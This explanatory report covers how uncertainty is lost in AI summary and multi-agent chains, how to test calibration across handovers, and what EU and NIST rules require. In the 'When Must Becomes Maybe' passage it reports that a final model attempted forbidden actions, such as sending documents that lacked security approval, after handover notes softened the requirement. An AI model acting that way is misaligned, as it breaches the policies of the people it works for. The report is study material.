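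Summaries can influence choices as well as memory. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports on research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one by a human. The AI summaries may have left out doubts and complaints like "the strap broke, though maybe I was unlucky", or their tone may have been more cheerful. The AI models also made things up 60% of the time when the researchers asked them about the products, but this figure doesn't measure how many summaries were false.

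### Sixteen officials and a fictional classifier

Most of these experiments tested members of the public. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) instead studied people who make or support national security decisions. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the study from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups, then ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials responded to reports based on the output of a fictional but plausible classifier.

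The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. They thought an AI finding was a good reason to investigate, but wanted corroboration from sources they could understand before taking drastic action.

The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model led the conversation, and the others couldn't follow parts of it. One participant said "I know so little about AI" and didn't feel confident enough to make a decision. More detail about uncertainty can therefore help one official while shutting another out of the discussion.

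Hughes and colleagues recommended a layered format to deal with this. Anyone should be able to understand the main report, with technical information available on request, perhaps in an annex. Experts could offer short optional briefings before important meetings. Analysts would condense a model's technical measures into its accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one confidence rating, which would help them choose the usual likelihood and confidence terms.

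Layers of detail work only if people know when to open them. Someone who reads "moderate confidence" can't tell whether the model is often wrong or this kind of case is new to it, and may not think to ask. The main report should therefore include any doubt, however technical, that could reverse the decision.

Most people in the study thought a final report usually needed to say only that analysts had used AI, with no further detail about the technology. Even that might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, since the officers may not have known that a chatbot produced the finding. But officials who distrust AI in general might then discount good findings as well as bad ones.

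The officials' wish for corroboration is sensible as long as the other source is independent, so a report should show where an AI finding and a human finding rest on the same evidence.

The exercise had no comparison group, and nobody scored the decisions. The officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study is good evidence of what senior officials ask for, but it can't show that they would decide better if they got it. The heads of the Joint Intelligence Committee and of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, praised the study in its foreword. It isn't clear whether the government has since adopted the recommendations, which also included standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems.

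### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people could check an uncertain answer. In the medical experiment, people could look for other evidence, and those who saw first-person hedges searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the multiple-choice experiment, people had only the model's answer and their own limited knowledge, and better hedges didn't improve their choices. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

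A decision maker's own evidence helps only if it is good enough, and AI summaries may weaken it. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, in which people who learned about a topic from chatbot summaries offered fewer concrete facts afterwards. An analyst who has read only summaries for a year may therefore be less able to act on a hedge than one who has kept reading the original reports.

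A hedge also has to distinguish less certain cases from more certain ones. If a hospital tool adds "possible" to every finding, its users will either ignore the word or distrust every finding, and both reactions are reasonable. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a music recommendation system in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. Accurate signals are a better goal than general caution, but they require a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

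There is little direct evidence about time pressure. People in the medical experiment spent 2.23 minutes on answers with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on those without. For a doctor with twenty patients, an extra 23 seconds each would add almost eight minutes. If she doesn't have that time, the hedge may leave her vaguely distrustful of the summary and unable to check it.

Dhami and colleagues suggest that pictures could help here because people take them in quickly, but their study didn't test this because participants had no time limit. Speed may not be the right goal. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which plotting the uncertainty as dots helped by making people slow down and think. Such a display could help less in a busy clinic than it did in the experiment.

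The loan specialists described earlier did better with a simple cut-off than with a full risk score, but they could not investigate further. The officer watching the Halden has her own evidence and can have someone question the witness again, so information about uncertainty is much more useful to her.

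## Testing the whole chain

Each experiment in the last section tested one kind of wording on one kind of reader. A hospital or coast guard relies on the whole evidence chain, so it has to test that chain from the raw evidence to the decision. Testing each part alone isn't enough, even if every part is well calibrated.

### Why calibrated parts don't make a calibrated whole

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge the whole task's chance of success. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each a 50% chance, so it is perfectly calibrated at both steps. Multiplying the two chances gives 25% for the whole task. But if a single coin toss decides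 both steps, the task succeeds 50% of the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Tests of the separate steps don't reveal ρ. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 77% if their errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

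Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error. The agent actually did so 62% of the time, because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

Multiplying success rates was therefore too cautious, but multiplying the agent's stated confidence can be far too optimistic. In a separate test with chains of four maths or trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 20 percentage points per question. For whole chains it was 36 to 53 points, mostly because the overconfidence compounded.

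Filters and people add further ways for a chain to go wrong. A classifier that is calibrated across all patients can be overconfident about those a later filter selects, if the filter uses anything besides the classifier's score. And when a summary replaces a number with words, readers have to infer from the words how confident to be, which no test of the software can measure.

### Scoring each handover

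Testers start with old cases whose outcomes they know. They run these cases through the chain and record the probability that the output conveys at each handover. If the output is text, they ask a sample of its usual readers to estimate the probability. They can then calculate a Brier score (lower is better) for each handover.

Suppose a model gives each of a set of patients a 70% chance of cancer, and 70% of them have it. The model's Brier score is

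0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Doctors who read its summaries come away believing 90%. Their score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

The doctors lost 0.04, which is the square of the gap between 90% and 70%. The model's probability was right, so the loss came from the handover between the model and the doctors, and retraining the model would waste money.

A handover can also lose resolution. Suppose that the model instead gives half the patients 50% and half 90%, correctly, and that the summary calls all of them "likely":

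| Where the testers measure | What it conveys | Brier score | Lost since the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 50% for half, 90% for half | 0.17 | |
| The word "likely" | At best, 70% for everyone | 0.21 | 0.04, all resolution |
| Doctors' estimates | 90% for everyone | 0.25 | 0.04, all calibration |

Scoring only the doctors would show that something is wrong, but not that there are two faults in different places. It can also miss a fault entirely. If a model outputs 85% when it should output 70%, and experienced doctors have learned to lower its estimate to 70%, the final score would show no error. If the vendor then fixes the model, the doctors' estimates could get worse, because they may keep lowering the model's output.

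The testers need more cases than they might expect. To detect that a stated 80% is really 70%, they need about

n = [(1.96√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

or roughly 140 cases. That gives them an 80% chance of noticing the problem and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there isn't one. All 140 must be cases with a stated chance of 80%, so the whole test set has to be several times larger. Halving the gap to five points raises the number to about 530.

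They should also report results for each step separately. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. After each step, the model estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. Its estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. The average calibration error over all steps was 12.5 points. Correcting every estimate with one formula cut that average to 2.8 points but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

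A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often on the same questions (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large, at 24.8 points.

A useless forecast can score well on calibration error alone. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. Correction brought its calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same chance of success, about 11%. Testers therefore also need to measure resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, at every handover.

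### Changing only the certainty

Testers can run a certainty-change test without knowing the outcomes of the cases. They take a real report and write a second version that differs only in how certain it sounds, for example by changing "possibly malignant" to "probably malignant". They then run both versions through the chain and check whether the summary, the reader's estimate and the decision change. No reader should see both versions of a case, because that would reveal the test's purpose.

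The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measurement | "Possibly" version | "Probably" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by doctors who read the full report | 35% | 67% | 32 points |
| Estimate by doctors who read the AI summary | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Share of summary readers who order a biopsy at once | 58% | 61% | 3 points |

These doctors respond to the hedge when they see it, but the summary passes on only an eighth of the difference. If the doctors with the full report had also moved by only four points, a more faithful summary wouldn't have helped much. The pairwise certainty judge described earlier can compare the two summaries, but only people can supply the other measurements.

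A decision can correctly stay the same when the probability changes. An officer who needs a 90% chance before boarding a ship should not board at either 40% or 60%. So the test needs some pairs whose probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It also needs pairs that differ only in style, such as "perhaps" and "possibly", because otherwise a chain that reacts to any change of wording would seem to pass.

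Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, ran this kind of test on AI agents. One agent answered part of a question and handed over its answer, its evidence and a probability that the answer was right. A second agent used these to answer the whole question. In a maths version, the second agent reviewed the first one's complete solution. Once the agents were trained, the researchers hid the probability or replaced it with a random number, and left everything else alone:

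| Probability the second agent received | Accuracy, multi-step questions | Accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| None | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random one | 49.3% | 73.1% |

The second agent clearly used the number. Hiding the number made little difference in maths, probably because the agent could check the solution itself, but a false number still misled it. A doctor who can open the scan is in a similar position, though doctors may not react to numbers as these agents do.

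### Planting conflicts, stale items and shared sources

Some faults appear only when particular pieces of evidence meet, and a random sample of old cases may contain very few of them. The testers can plant them in copies of real files, each with a matching control:

| What the testers plant | What should happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A note that contradicts another | The reader sees both | The same file without the contradiction |
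| A seven-year-old description of a building | The reader sees its age | The same description, dated last week |
| One witness's account in three differently worded reports | The probability stays where one report put it | Accounts from three independent witnesses |

Without the controls, software could catch every planted conflict by marking every file as contradictory, and it could avoid counting any witness twice by ignoring all witnesses after the first.

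If the chain catches all 100 planted conflicts, the testers can rule out a miss rate much above 3% for conflicts of that kind. Real conflicts may be harder to spot, because people who write test cases tend to make the contradictions clear-cut. The testers should also plant some items in places the software doesn't search. In the Minab case, for example, notes planted inside the target database would never have exposed the missing link that was reported but not confirmed.

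AI models can be shared sources too. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) combined the confidence of the two models in each of 30 pairs, using five benchmarks. Adding up the evidence from both models made the result overconfident because their signals were correlated. Discounting for this dependence made the confidence much more reliable without changing the answers.

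The most detailed planting experiment tracked a warning instead of a probability. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave models office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval for sending out a document. One model reviewed the task and correctly identified the problem. A model then wrote a handover note, and a final model acted on that note without seeing the full policy.

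The final model never took a forbidden action when the note stated the requirement directly. When the note deferred the matter to whoever was responsible for it, 77% of notes no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the final model tried the forbidden action in 61% of runs. One note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

Checking only the final action would have missed much of the damage. Light summarising weakened or lost the requirement in 25% of notes but caused no forbidden actions. In another test, Sun and colleagues gave the final model a set of mostly damaged notes and told it to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to 1.6%, but the notes were as bad as before, and the next reader might not get the same instruction.

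The tasks were artificial, and the final model was instructed to trust the note and not to stop for mere caveats. A suspicious human would probably have taken fewer forbidden actions. Still, a medical hedge could fail in the same way if a summary keeps "possibly inflammatory" but presents cancer as certain in the next sentence.

### Deciding from raw and from processed evidence

The tests so far can find faults, but they can't show whether people are better off with the AI. Finding that out requires matched groups to decide the same cases, one group from raw evidence and the other from processed evidence. For example, thirty doctors could each decide every case once, half from full files and half from summaries, with the halves chosen at random. Adding summaries written by people would show whether any loss comes from the AI or from summarising in general.

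Time is the hardest condition to match. Suppose doctors make the wrong decision in 8% of cases with the full file, which takes 20 minutes to read, and in 10% with a summary, which takes five. The full file produces fewer errors per case, but in 100 minutes a doctor can read only five full files, compared with twenty summaries, so fifteen patients are left waiting. The testers should therefore run one comparison with unlimited time and another at the pace of a real clinic.

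An overall error rate can also hide harm in the cases where a lost caveat matters. If a lost caveat could change the decision for one patient in ten, and summaries cause 20 more wrong decisions per 100 such patients, the overall error rate rises by only two percentage points. Testers should include extra cases of this kind and report their results separately. Even with these extra cases, the test has to be large. Distinguishing a 15% error rate from a 10% one takes about 690 decisions per group, and more if the same few doctors make them all, because one doctor's decisions resemble each other.

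Test participants must get the same kind of summaries that decision makers will get in actual use. The British asylum pilots didn't meet this requirement, because specialists removed the worst summaries before participants saw them. Most of the hospital studies had clinicians grade the texts, which doesn't show what they would have decided after reading them.

### Watching the chain in use

A chain that passes its tests can fail a month later if the vendor updates a model or the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital should rerun a fixed set of test cases after every change, alongside the regular sampling of discarded items.

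The hospital can recalculate the calibration scores as new outcomes come in. If 50 patients a month receive a stated probability of 80%, it takes about three months to collect the 140 cases needed to detect a ten-point gap between that probability and the observed rate. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To account for this, the hospital can set a stricter threshold for each test or treat a single alarm as a reason to collect more data.

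The system's actions distort the outcomes it learns from. If doctors treat every patient the software flags, some correct warnings will look like false alarms because the treatment worked. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that stop when their confidence is low, since testers then see only the steps where the agent continued. They recommend turning off the stopping rule during the test or correcting for the selection. A hospital can't withhold treatment to improve its statistics, so it would have to use the correction or record new software's scores for a while before anyone acts on them.

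### How far research on multi-step systems has got

Passing a calibrated probability forward seems to help in longer chains. Fan and colleagues trained their agents on questions with one handover, then tested them on harder questions with more:

| Handovers | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy without | Brier score with | Brier score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.9% | 32.4% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
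| 3 | 20.2% | 17.2% | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The agents without probabilities were very overconfident in their final answers. The score of 0.17 is slightly worse than the 0.16 a program would get by giving every answer a 20.2% chance of being right, which is the share of answers that were right. The agents' probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76 (0.5 would be guessing).

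Passing on a poorly calibrated probability can be worse than passing on none. When the second agent had to merge two reports, removing part of the calibration training lowered accuracy to 51.8%, compared with 54.8% for agents that passed on no probability. This is a reason to test a confidence score before showing it to doctors.

Other researchers try to estimate how much doubt each step inherits. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes UProp, which divides an agent's uncertainty into a part from the current step and a part from earlier ones. This is close to what a tester at a handover wants to know. Another method, SAUP, weights each step's uncertainty by the step's context. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), SAUP improved the AUC by up to 20% compared with looking only at the final step. But both methods need repeated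 runs, the model's internal probabilities or labeled training examples, which customers of a commercial AI service often can't get.

Methods for estimating confidence in single answers don't transfer reliably to whole agent runs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested three families of these methods on such runs, using five models and four sets of tasks, and found that the results were useful but uneven.

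*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should measure handovers directly, for example by counting how often the next step accepts a shaky result. Confidence laundering is the paper's term for a doubtful decision looking reliable because it arrives as a tidy answer or a completed form. In a small experiment with one small model, signals from inside the model preserved information about its uncertainty better than a score or a written explanation did. Those signals might help a second program, but a doctor can't read them.

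Some papers on summarisation don't test how well a system handles uncertainty, even when that is their stated purpose. In *Trustworthy Summarization via Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Awareness in Large Language Models*, Pan and Wu (2025) present a summariser for high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, but they tested it on news articles and scored it mainly by how many words and phrases its summaries shared with human ones. A summary can score well on that measure even if it omits the one word, such as "possibly", that marked a claim as uncertain.

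Lin and colleagues found no benchmark for agents that covers several fields as well as the existing benchmarks for single answers do. The experiments described here show how uncertainty gets lost between AI steps, but they end with a program's answer or action rather than a decision by a person such as a doctor or officer.

### When the right answer is rare, secret or unknown

Testing probability estimates for rare events requires enormous samples. Detecting that a stated 0.1% is really 0.2% takes roughly 10,000 cases, and no intelligence agency has 10,000 similar crises to study. An agency can, however, test the more common claims that the rare one depends on, such as whether a ship's cargo matches its manifest. Poor calibration on cargo would be a clear warning, though good calibration doesn't guarantee that estimates of the risk of war are also well calibrated.

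Sometimes nobody learns the outcome, as when an officer lets a ship go and never finds out what it carried. Scoring estimates only for the ships she boarded would leave out most of the doubtful ones. The coast guard could inspect a small random share of the others, if the law allows it. Otherwise, an expert panel can read the full files and agree on a probability for each ship. Comparing readers' estimates with the panel's shows how well the chain conveyed the evidence, although the evidence itself may have been misleading.

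Outside researchers also can't see classified outcomes. Cleared staff could run a test that outsiders designed and publish only the scores. Old declassified cases are easier to share, but a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes. A model that summarises the 2002 reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories with great caution may have learned from later books that the source, Curveball, made the laboratories up. Changing the names helps only if the model can't identify the case from the remaining details.

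Certainty-change tests and planted items avoid much of this because the testers know what they changed. But testers still have to judge thousands of summaries, usually with an AI judge that may share the summariser's tendencies. In the certainty experiments described earlier, gpt-5.4-mini was both the judge and one of the models being judged.

Suppose a summariser overstates 100 hedged claims. An AI judge that doesn't share the summariser's biases catches 90 of them. A second judge, trained in the same way as the summariser, accepts half of the overstatements as normal wording. It catches 90% of the rest, or 45, and misses 55. Both judges might catch 90% of the errors in test sentences that people have altered by hand, so this usual check wouldn't reveal the difference. To find it, people have to check a random sample of the real summaries, including ones that the judge passed. A judge from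 another company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that are relevant to these tests, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

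From then on, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, their makers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration. A company could truthfully declare that its classifier is right 90% of the time without finding out what doctors believe after reading its output. The Act's article on human oversight comes closer to addressing this, because it requires makers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much.

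Technical standards could fill in the details, but most are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Some of the chains may fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, and the maker of a summariser could try to claim this exemption.

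The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary, so it has no date in force. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during use, and reporting the results with measures of uncertainty. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists confidently stated falsehoods and excessive reliance on AI among the risks to manage. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it named concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, not measurement. Neither the framework nor Article 15 limits how far a reader's belief may differ from what the evidence supports.
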